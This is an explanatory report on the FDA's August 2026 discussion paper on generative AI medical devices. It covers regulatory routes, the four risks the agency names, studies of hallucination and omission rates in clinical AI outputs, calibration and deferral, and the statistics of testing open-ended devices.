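# The Risks the FDA Named for Generative AI Medical Devices in August 2026

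## The discussion paper and the AI devices authorized before it

On 18 August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before companies may sell them in the United States, published a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI produces new content, such as a chatbot's answer or a synthetic image. The FDA wrote on the paper's web page that devices using generative AI "may introduce unique risks" compared with traditional software and other AI devices. It asked manufacturers, clinicians, researchers and the public for comments by 19 October.

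The FDA has authorized more than 1,600 devices that include AI, which this report calls "earlier AI devices". Most take a fixed kind of data and produce a fixed kind of prediction, such as a flag on a scan, a score, or a measurement.

### When software counts as a medical device

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device by its maker's purpose, covering products intended for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), a brief for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a program that transcribes a doctor's notes, which probably falls outside the definition. If the same program starts to suggest diagnoses or treatments, the FDA could regulate those functions as a device. The definition does not depend on the technology a product uses. According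 to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the FDA repeats this principle in the new paper: it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices."

A device can be a standalone program, such as one that measures tumors on images, or software that runs a piece of hardware, such as a handheld ultrasound probe. Some software that meets the definition still isn't reviewed, because the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against low-risk products like medication reminders. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes clinical decision support software, which advises clinicians, from the definition if it meets several criteria. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice.

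These boundaries explain why generative AI is already common in health products that the FDA has never reviewed. In 2024, the glucose-sensor company Dexcom added a generative feature that turns users' data into wellness recommendations, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to the agency. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the publication that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

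### Three classes, three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I is for products with minimal potential for harm, such as tongue depressors. Class II is for moderate-risk devices, including many AI devices. Class III is for devices that sustain life or pose significant risk. How a device reaches the market depends largely on its class and whether a similar product exists.

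Most take the 510(k) route. The sponsor is the company that submits the device and is responsible for its safety and effectiveness. It must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. This is the fastest route and often requires no clinical trial. When a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the sponsor can request De Novo classification. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type, with special controls that products of that type must meet. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires robust clinical evidence from the sponsor and the FDA's most thorough review.

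Whichever route a sponsor takes, it must state the device's intended use (its general medical purpose) and its indications for use (the conditions, patients and settings it is meant for). The FDA reviews the device's safety and effectiveness only for that stated use.

The FDA has authorized nearly all AI devices by comparing them with older devices. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found in 2025 that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices on the agency's list, or 96%, had gone through 510(k). A generative product that does something no authorized device does would have no obvious predicate, so its sponsor might have to begin with De Novo.

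The FDA authorizes a particular version of a product. A sponsor that later wants to change the software must determine whether the change requires a new submission. Since 2019 the FDA has developed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which Congress wrote into law in 2022. In the plan, the sponsor describes the modifications it intends to make, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the sponsor can make those changes without a new submission, as long as the device stays within its intended use.

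### How an earlier AI device works

For example, a program might look for bleeding in the brain on CT scans of adults' heads, taken to a stated technical standard. A neural network, which its developers trained on thousands of scans with known diagnoses, turns each scan's pixels into a number between 0 and 1. If the number exceeds a fixed threshold, the program flags the scan by moving it to the top of the radiologist's worklist. The program's only output is whether the scan is flagged, and the same scan gives the same result as long as the software stays the same.

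Testing such a program mostly means counting its correct and incorrect answers. The sponsor gathers scans not used in training, from a mix of hospitals, scanners and patients that resembles the intended population. Expert radiologists decide which scans show a bleed. Suppose 200 scans show bleeding and 300 do not, and the program flags 184 of the first group and 30 of the second. Its sensitivity, the share of real bleeds it detects, is 184/200, or 92%. Its specificity, the share of scans without bleeding that it does not flag, is 270/300, or 90%. With 200 positive scans, standard statistical methods give a margin of error for the sensitivity of about four percentage points either way.

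The calculation applies to future patients only because a few hundred scans can represent those the program will process, and because every output is clearly right or wrong. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA says reviewers have relied on extensive testing across "a representative sample of device inputs and outputs", but that the range of both may be too large for this to be practical for generative devices.

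### How many there are, and how they have fared

According to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs, the FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, the most recent authorized on 29 June. The total at the end of 2025 was 1,451. FDA Law Blog counted ten authorizations in the first ten years after 1995 and 253 in 2024. Sandalow and colleagues found that radiology accounted for 77% of the devices in July 2025 and cardiology for 9%. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study of the list to the end of 2025, which also found that growth was concentrated in specialties that use a lot of imaging.

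In September 2026 Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but had not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled one. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reached the same conclusion from the updated version of the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*. The list is weak evidence for this conclusion because the FDA warns that it is not comprehensive, since staff identify entries from AI-related terms in public summaries. The 2025 version still described the labeling of products with large language models as a plan for a future update. UpDoc's device is also a disputed case, since Innolitics counts it as a cleared device with a language model in it.

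The earlier devices were easier to test, but few appear to have been tested for their effect on patients. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports a study that found evaluations of patient outcomes for only three of more than 1,300 cleared devices. Accuracy alone does not show that a device helps patients. The bleed detector could catch 92% of bleeds and still help nobody if radiologists would have read the urgent scans just as soon without it. The 510(k) route, which emphasizes equivalence, seldom requires companies to measure patient outcomes.

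Even the accuracy evidence is hard for outsiders to inspect. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin and colleagues (2025) audited the public summaries of 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023. The summaries gave no study design for 46.7% of the devices, no training sample size for 53.3%, and no demographic information about patients for 95.5%. Reporting of safety assessments was also incomplete. FDA reviewers may have seen more, because the confidential submissions are longer than the public summaries, but hospitals deciding whether to buy a device usually cannot see those submissions.

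Lin and colleagues found that companies had recalled 40 of the 691 devices (5.8%) in 113 recalls, mostly over software problems. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) matched a later list of 950 devices against the FDA's recall records and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

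About one in sixteen of the earlier AI devices has had a recall, a figure best read as a rough measure of the failures people noticed. The true failure rate could be lower, because the FDA counts corrections such as software patches as recalls, and the fault may not be in the AI. It could also be higher, because a company can't recall a device until somebody notices a fault. If a detector misses a bleed and the radiologist catches it, or nobody traces the harm to the software, no recall is recorded.

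### How a generative model produces text

A large language model, the type of generative model behind chatbots, writes one small piece of text at a time. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. From the text so far, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p(i) is the probability of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end.

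If the text so far is "The scan shows no sign of", the model might give "bleeding" a probability of 70% and "fracture" 20%, with the remaining 10% spread over other words. In one run out of five, the model will produce "fracture", and the rest of the answer will build on it. Small uncertainties add up over a longer answer. If the most likely token has a probability of 95% at every step, only about 8% of 50-token answers will use the most likely token every time, since 0.95 to the power of 50 is about 0.077. Two runs on the same question can therefore differ in wording and sometimes in substance.

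The loop does not compare the sentence with the patient's record or a textbook, so developers who want such a check must build it outside the model. The model also has no short list of possible outputs for a tester to work through, unlike the detector, which can only flag or not flag.

### The paper's status and contents

The Digital Health Center of Excellence, a unit of the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH), wrote the discussion paper. The paper is 30 pages long, contains 26 numbered questions, and has no legal force. The FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and does not convey what evidence the agency will expect in future submissions. The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority for the approaches it describes.

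Many companies had expected draft guidance by this point, according to the law firm Covington. The FDA had already taken generative devices to its outside advisers in 2024 and 2025. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) compares the process to the FDA's policy on AI devices in general, which began with a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, with the key guidance following years later. In the meantime, the FDA set its practice through individual authorizations. The first PCCPs appeared in 2020, before either the statute or the guidance. The process may move faster this time, because the discussion paper has drawn more than 500 comments, by the count in RAPS's *GenAI*, and the FDA has put AI among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance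 on AI, surgical robots next year*.

The paper defines a generative AI-enabled device as a device, in the legal sense, in which generative methods or models are "integral to the device's output or functionality", in the words of Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the paper's five groups of questions: risk assessment, premarket evaluation, postmarket monitoring, master files for foundation models, and agentic AI.

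The FDA outlines a two-axis risk grid based on how independently a function acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

The part on premarket evaluation borrows from the way medicine assesses trainees. A licensing board samples a young doctor's knowledge and judgment rather than testing her on every case she might meet, and supervisors then watch her practice. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach in two stages. The first, benchmarking, puts the finished device through defined, reusable non-clinical tests. Innolitics counts ten elements in the proposal, among them recognizing an emergency, staying within scope, calculating doses correctly and performing equally well across patient groups. The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks whether the device performs as intended in real or clinically representative use. In the least demanding form, a sponsor might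 run the device on past patients' data, or in a live clinic with its outputs hidden from the staff. The most demanding form is a prospective trial, which the agency says would not be necessary in every case.

Lenz, who advises device makers, doubts that this is as new as it sounds, because she considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be essentially verification and validation, which device makers already perform. She points out that the FDA wants acceptance criteria fixed in advance but does not discuss how a sponsor should write the design requirements those criteria come from. Such requirements are easy to write for the bleed detector, but for a program that converses with patients, somebody must first decide what counts as a good enough conversation. Covington notes that the FDA also does not explain how positions on the risk grid would correspond to Classes I, II and III, or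 how much evidence each would require.

For devices already on sale, the agency describes periodic re-benchmarking, clinician review of sampled outputs, and monitoring for changes in performance over time (drift). It then asks whether strong monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before a device reaches the market. Companies would benefit from a yes because they could defer some of the cost of gathering evidence until after launch. But Lenz notes that CDRH, the FDA's device center, has offered this kind of flexibility in earlier guidance and has been reluctant to grant it in practice.

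An FDA decision one month after the paper supports her view. The company Harrison.ai had asked the agency to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already had a similar cleared device. In return, it offered monitoring after launch, transparency measures and training plans. The FDA refused on 17 September 2026 and kept four types of radiology software under premarket review, according to *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*, a Chinese-language news report by 康 (2026). The agency found that neither the petition nor the public comments showed that the review was unnecessary for safety and effectiveness. The ruling concerns earlier AI devices and does not bind the FDA on generative ones. Still, if the FDA will not accept such measures in place of premarket review for products it has reviewed for decades, it would need a particular reason to accept them for products that are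 harder to test.

The last two groups of questions are narrower. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The company that builds it is often not the device's sponsor. The FDA asks whether these companies might voluntarily file confidential information about their models for its reviewers to consult. It also asks what extra scrutiny is needed for agentic systems, which are generative systems that plan and carry out several steps, often with outside tools.

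### What sets these devices apart, and the four risks

The agency argues for treating generative devices differently because they may accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks, and give different outputs for similar inputs, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Many are also built on foundation models from other companies, which disclose varying amounts about their training data, design and testing.

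Generative AI devices may also change over time, and the model is only one of the parts that can change. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the others: the prompts, which are the developer's standing instructions to the model; the retrieval strategy, which selects documents for the model to draw on; the guardrails, which block unwanted outputs; the orchestration logic, which coordinates the components; and the user interface. The FDA sees benefits in this flexibility, including more personalized outputs and better handling of unfamiliar inputs. But according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency also thinks these characteristics make it harder to confine a product to its intended use.

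The FDA names four risks, which Eglovitch reports as follows:

- **False outputs that look authentic.** The device may produce a confabulation, also called a hallucination, which is a false output that it presents as if it were true and that a user may not recognize as false.
- **Uncertain limits of intended use.** It may be unclear where the medical purpose of the device stops.
- **Limited visibility into third-party models.** The sponsor may be unable to see much of how another company's foundation model, on which its device depends, works.
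- **Degrading performance.** The device or its components may perform worse across test environments and in real-world use over the life of the product.

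## False outputs that look authentic

The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, takes its definition of confabulation from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The briefing's example is a program that adds a diagnosis nobody raised when summarizing a conversation between a doctor and a patient. Most researchers call this "hallucination", though their definitions vary.

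Other errors are easy to confuse with confabulation. An omission leaves out something the reader needed, such as a drug allergy. An outdated answer repeats guidance that was right when the developers gathered the training data but has changed since. A wrong prediction is an incorrect choice from a fixed set of answers, as when the bleed detector fails to flag a scan that shows bleeding.

Telling false outputs from correct ones takes work. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 cases in which a verifier had flagged an answer about European heart guidelines. The audit classed 284 (47%) as true hallucinations. Another 37 answers matched a different version of the guidelines, 50 reflected differences between sources, and the verifier was wrong about the other 235. Among 59 hallucinations that experts confirmed, 42%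 were wrong numerical thresholds, 24% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10% were fabricated attributions. Most of these errors were slight changes to real guidance, which a doctor reading quickly could easily miss.

### Why fluent text can be false

A language model generates likely words without checking them against the patient's record. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, attributes invented measurements and comparisons to this process.

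Radiologists often compare a patient's X-ray with earlier ones, so many of their reports contain phrases like "unchanged since the previous study". A model trained on these reports learns to produce such phrases, and may do so even when the patient has never had an X-ray before. The false sentence is as fluent as a true one because the same process produces both.

In stroke care, for example, *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* gives hallucination rates of 23–25% for small models that summarized reports on the removal of clots from brain arteries. The models named the wrong side of the body in 45% of the hallucinations and the wrong reopened vessel in another 31%. The researchers suspect that the models combine these terms incorrectly because the reports repeat them so often and use so many different names for vessel segments.

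*Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* points out that a model that reads images may misread the picture, or read it correctly and then describe it wrongly. A false detail in the prompt can also lead to a false output. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a July 2026 review, reports that models have elaborated on fabricated clinical inputs in up to 82% of cases. If a question mentions a test result that does not exist, the most likely continuation is often a discussion of that result.

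Developers can reduce these errors by having the system retrieve trusted documents and give them to the model with the question. But *Large language models in healthcare*, a September 2026 review, notes that retrieval causes failures of its own when the documents are incomplete, outdated or irrelevant.

### Two devices and the same X-ray

A 26-year-old man came to a Seoul emergency department with chest pain. His X-ray showed a large pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. An earlier AI device built to detect pneumothorax could only flag this film or miss it.

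*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the reports that five models wrote for the same chest X-ray. Lingshu missed the pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The other four described it, but MedVersa added a statement about communication with a physician, which the image could not have shown. MedGemma listed a tumor, infection or fluid as possible explanations for lung tissue that the trapped air had plainly compressed.

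Lingshu's miss can be measured with the statistics that reviewers use for earlier devices, because it lowers sensitivity just as a missed bleed would. Lim and colleagues calculated sensitivity and specificity for the written reports by using software to extract 15 predefined findings from each and checking them against a same-day CT scan. For example, MedGemma's reports had a sensitivity of 71.8% and a specificity of 75.0% for fluid around the lungs.

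MedVersa's remark about a physician doesn't fit that scheme. Calculating specificity requires dividing by the number of chances to raise a false alarm. A detector has one chance per healthy patient, but a report generator could invent a phone call, an earlier scan, a measurement, a family history or almost anything else, so its chances can't be counted. Testers can score any finding they list in advance, but an invention is usually something nobody listed.

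Researchers therefore count confabulations per sentence or per report, and the two rates differ widely. One false sentence in a 20-sentence report gives a rate of 5% by sentence and 100% by report.

### How often models confabulate

Lim and colleagues used X-rays from 478 emergency patients. Three chest radiologists rated the models' reports and the hospital's original ones without being told which was which. Anything that a single frontal X-ray could not provide, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, counted as a hallucination, while a falsely reported pneumothorax counted as a diagnostic error. The table gives the shares of the radiologists' ratings and the typical report lengths.

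| Report writer | Median words | Hallucination | Unacceptable, clinically significant miss | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 5 | 0.1% | 13.9% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 10 | 0.3% | 5.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 5.4% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 11.0% | 43.0% | 88.0% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 12.3% | 25.9% | 88.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 78.4% |

AIRead's result is the most encouraging in the table, since its output contained almost no invented findings and it had fewer serious misses than the radiologists. The result needs some discounting because at least one author is affiliated with AIRead's maker, Soombit.ai, all the patients came from one hospital, and a national strike had increased the workload of the radiologists in the comparison. Even so, confabulation rates ranged from 0.3% to 17.4% on the same films, which suggests that the rate depends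 heavily on how developers build a product. Confabulation and misdiagnosis are also separate problems, since MAIRA-2 had the highest confabulation rate but Lingshu had by far the most serious misses.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest manual count of hallucinations in written notes. The team, from the note-writing company Tortus AI, ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each producing notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) and classed 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

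The notes averaged 29 sentences, so a rate of 1.47% means about four hallucinated sentences for every ten notes, and one major hallucination for about every five. Doctors' own notes are also imperfect, and Asgari and colleagues cite estimates of at least one error and four omissions per note.

The average also combines configurations that performed very differently. Rewriting the prompt, partly by telling the model to write "unknown" when the transcript lacked a detail, cut major hallucinations from four to one across 25 notes. Having the model first break the transcript into separate facts raised them from four to 25. Results for one configuration are therefore weak evidence about another, even when both use the same model.

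Hallucination rates have been higher in decision support. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, published in July 2026, tested six language models on treatment advice for acute stroke. Used alone, the models had a mean hallucination rate of 33.6%. A system that divided the work among several cooperating models lowered this to 20.6% and reduced omissions from 38.5% to 24.5%. Treatment advice requires a model to add something to the record, so there are more opportunities for false content than in a summary.

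These percentages aren't directly comparable. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 reporting checklist, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% in medical summarization alone. The rates vary partly because studies differ in what they count as a hallucination. A doctor who hears about thirst, weight loss and frequent urination may write "possible diabetes" even though nobody used the word. A strict reviewer would count the same inference by a model as a hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that such clinical inference is different from fabrication, and that many published rates use criteria too strict to distinguish the two.

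Newer models do better on some tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, a 2024 preprint, clinicians found no errors in 33% of GPT-4's summaries and 10% of the older GPT-3.5's. But progress on text has not carried over fully to images. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested six models that process both, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Five of the six invented disease on a normal chest X-ray and reported near-perfect confidence. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, so these results apply to models roughly a year old. *HalluCXR* also found that longer answers were more likely to contain hallucinations. Lim's results do not show that pattern across models, since MedGemma wrote the longest reports but invented less than did three models that wrote much shorter ones. However, the two studies counted different things.

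Omissions may be the larger danger. Asgari and colleagues found that the notes left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). Of these omissions, 286 (17%) were major, more than three times the number of major hallucinations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, published in January 2026, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI chart summaries and also reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. The FDA does not list omission separately among the four risks it names, but its proposed benchmarks would test whether a device gathers and analyzes information completely.

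Inventions are more dangerous individually. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a 2026 study of a Japanese hospital, applied Asgari's categories and classed 10 of 19 hallucinations as major, including five of the six outright fabrications. These numbers are small but consistent with this pattern.

### Whether clinicians notice

Eglovitch reports that the FDA is concerned about confabulations that "may appear authentic to users". Lim's figures show that the language of AI-written radiology reports can give this impression. Radiologists rated Lingshu's and MedVersa's reports as clear 88% of the time, more often than those of the hospital's own radiologists, but they recorded a serious miss in 43% of their ratings of Lingshu's reports. A reader who treats clear writing as a sign of careful work would therefore trust some reports with serious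 misses.

People checking for confabulations also disagree about which sentences contain them. For *CARE* (2026), two clinicians checked the same 228 sentences for hallucinations. One marked 12 and the other marked six, but only four were the same. They agreed more often on another set of 465 sentences, marking 32 and 28 with 24 in common. The disagreements could reflect errors that one of them overlooked or different ideas of what the source supported, and in either case a single clinician's review is an uncertain safeguard.

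Reviewers in studies are also better placed to catch errors than clinicians at work. Asgari's doctors were assigned to find errors and had the transcript to check against. A doctor who opens a summary usually wants to avoid reading the whole chart, and checking every sentence would cancel the time saved. One summary in the chart-review study described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate". Both words are commonly used for that condition, so a reader could detect the error only by checking the record.

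Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it or using one's own judgment. The usual safeguard for AI-drafted reports, review by a radiologist, invites this bias. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025) describes a workflow in which the radiologist verifies and edits the AI's draft, much as a senior doctor does with a trainee's. Reviewers miss errors even in drafts written by people. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, an October 2026 study from China, cites evidence that experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but consequential errors when they double-read reports. It adds that senior radiologists at large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average.

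A radiologist who checks 100 of MAIRA-2's draft reports a day would see about 17 with invented content and would soon learn to look for it. With AIRead, the radiologist would see one every three or four days. Patients are clearly better off with AIRead, but it may reduce harm by less than it reduces errors, because someone who almost never finds a mistake has less reason to keep looking. The size of this effect is uncertain. Lim and colleagues did not test radiologists working with the drafts, and studies that count errors in finished text can't measure how a reader's attention changes over months.

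According to Innolitics, the FDA says a benchmark of a device's communication might test for automation bias. Crowell & Moring report that the agency is also considering a higher risk rating for measurement functions because users often cannot verify the basis for a measurement. Patients have even less information than clinicians for checking an answer.

### The case that this is an old problem

Earlier AI devices also make mistakes and attract misplaced trust. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) examines three cases involving predictive and rule-based systems, all from before generative AI was common in clinics. Users trusted vendors' assurances and followed procedures without understanding them. The review identifies the same patterns in the literature on language models and suggests the risks may be greater there.

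An earlier device's errors can also be just as hard to see. When the bleed detector misses a bleed, the scan keeps its place in the queue and looks like any other unflagged scan, so a radiologist who relies on the queue gets no warning. By this reasoning, a device that sometimes writes a false sentence is another imperfect tool that clinicians must learn to supervise.

The argument is strongest for false findings. A generator that reports a nonexistent pneumothorax has made the same error as a detector that flags one, and the radiologist can check both by looking at the image. The argument is weaker for invented context. If the report claims that a nodule has not grown since last year, the radiologist must search the archive for a scan that may not exist. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* requires checking the side of the body and the units, as well as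 every number against the measured record, every finding against the images, and any comparison against the earlier report.

Users also know less in advance about where a generator will fail. In the example test of the bleed detector, the program flagged 214 scans and was wrong about 30 of them, or one in seven. A radiologist who knows that rate can treat each flag accordingly. A hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence is less useful for judging a particular sentence, because a dose and a polite closing line differ in how likely they are to be false and in the consequences if they are. A false statement can also remain in the patient's record, where the next clinician may read it as something a colleague observed.

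These differences are smaller for narrower generative products. AIRead's typical report was ten words long and described almost nothing beyond what the film showed, which makes AIRead much closer to a detector than to a chatbot that discusses the whole patient.

### Testing for false confidence

A device could help users by showing when it is likely to be wrong. This requires calibration, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 95% of the answers that a well-calibrated device gives with 95% confidence are correct.

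Suppose a device answers 300 questions. It gives 200 answers with 95% confidence, of which 150 (75%) are right, and 100 answers with 60% confidence, of which 57 are right. The gaps are 20 and 3 percentage points. A common summary, called expected calibration error, weights each gap by its share of the answers:

ECE = (200/300 × 20) + (100/300 × 3) ≈ 14 percentage points

A language model's word probabilities are not enough to identify false outputs. They measure how likely a word is to come next, not how likely the finished statement is to be true. A model may split its probability among several correct phrasings, so that each one scores low, or assign a very high probability to a phrase that is common in reports but wrong for this patient. The models in *HalluCXR* that reported near-perfect confidence in invented findings were badly calibrated when a warning would have been most useful.

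In 2024, the FDA's advisers discussed the need for companies to include uncertainty estimates in their submissions, according to RAPS. The discussion paper now proposes three safety benchmarks, one of which covers calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral. Deferral means that the device hands the question to a clinician instead of answering it. As Innolitics summarizes the proposal, false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. For example, a device would fail if it presented one side's view as settled fact when two medical societies disagree about a treatment, or if it did the same with a threshold that the latest guideline had changed. The benchmark would therefore catch outdated answers that a strict definition of confabulation leaves out.

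Deferral is only as reliable as the device's calibration. If the device in the example defers whenever its confidence is below 90%, it withholds 43 wrong answers and 57 right ones. It still gives 50 wrong answers with 95% confidence, whereas a well-calibrated device would give about ten. Raising the threshold until the device defers on everything would prevent the errors but make it useless, and excessive refusal is also a failure under the proposed benchmark for staying within scope.

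Agreement between different versions of a system may also help identify hallucinations. In the audit of answers about heart guidelines, 56% of the items flagged in all four arms of the experiment were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one. A clinician would still have to check each item, because 44% of those flagged in all four arms were not true hallucinations.

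## Open-ended inputs and variable outputs

Hallucination rates describe the cases researchers chose to test, but before authorizing a device, the FDA also has to judge how it will perform on untested cases. Eglovitch reports that the agency usually relies on testing a representative sample for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs", but doubts this will work for generative devices. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA says it "may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input".

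Earlier AI devices aren't tested on every possible input either. No two heads produce the same image, so the bleed detector could receive more different scans than anyone could test. Testing a few hundred was enough because hospitals keep past scans, and the sponsor could draw a sample of them that resembled future scans. The margin of error in a random sample depends on how many cases the sponsor tests, and hardly at all on how many are possible.

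Drawing such a sample is much harder for a program that, for example, chats with patients about their headaches and advises them whether to seek care. Nobody has an archive of conversations with a program that is not yet on sale. Records of patients talking to doctors are an imperfect substitute, because people may tell a machine different things, and what they type depends on what the program has just asked. If it asks ten questions and each has four common answers, a conversation can take 4^10 paths, or about a million, and the sponsor has to guess which ones patients will take most often.

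### Cases, wordings and repeated runs

The program's advice can vary because patients have different conditions, such as a migraine or a burst artery. It can also vary because the same patient might describe the same pain as "the worst headache of my life" or "my head is killing me". It could change even if the patient typed the same words twice, because a language model chooses its words at random.

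Earlier devices have milder versions of these problems. *Practical Statistical Considerations*, a 2023 guide to validating AI diagnostic devices, lists precision, meaning repeatability and reproducibility, as one of four aspects to check. Two scans of one patient taken minutes apart differ slightly in position and noise, which could move the bleed detector's score from 0.51 to 0.49, below a threshold of 0.5. But the same image file always gives the same result, so the sponsor needs to run each file only once.

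At a temperature of zero, a language model always picks the highest-scoring token. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports exactly repeatable output at this setting on the researchers' own computers, but it also cites research in which models set up to be repeatable still gave varying output. Part of the cause was rounding, which can differ slightly with the number of requests a server processes together. Even a perfectly repeatable model could give a patient a different answer if she described the same headache in other words.

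### What a clean test can establish

Suppose the headache program handles 300 test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about three divided by the number of cases. If the true rate were higher than that, a test with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. Among 100,000 patients, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures.

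The calculation assumes that the sponsor draws each case independently and from the same mix of patients who will later use the program, that the program stays the same, and that the graders recognize every failure. If the graders catch only half the failures, the bound rises to about 2%.

The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across all patients. If six of the 300 test patients are pregnant, six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in pregnant patients. A headache during pregnancy can be a sign of dangerously high blood pressure. The sponsor also cannot reach 300 independent results by rewording a few cases. Testing 30 patients with ten wordings each produces 300 conversations, but if success depends only on the patient, the test contains only 30 independent results and the bound is about 10%.

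Repeated runs raise a separate problem. A case that fails in 2% of runs will pass a single test 98% of the time. Over 50 runs, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64, or 64%

provided each run is independent and carries the same 2% risk. To have a 95% chance of seeing that failure even once, a tester would need 149 runs of this one case. Doing the same for all 300 cases would produce 44,700 conversations to grade.

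Running each case once is enough to estimate the average failure rate, but it does not show how the failures are distributed. An average of 2% could mean that every case fails in one run out of 50, or that six cases in 300 fail every time. A patient who asked again would probably get better advice in the first situation, but in the second she would get the same bad advice twice and might trust it more. Developers can find and study six cases that always fail more easily than occasional failures that could occur in any case, which are hard to reproduce. Running the whole test again would distinguish the two situations, because the same six cases would fail again only in the second.

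### How much answers change in practice

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) describes a test of four systems that answer questions about pathology slides (magnified images of tissue). Paraphrasing the questions changed 8–23% of the systems' answers but did not detectably change their accuracy. The changes can cancel out. A system that gets 60 of 100 questions right still scores 60 if rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Even the most stable system, SlideChat, changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence framing the question varied.

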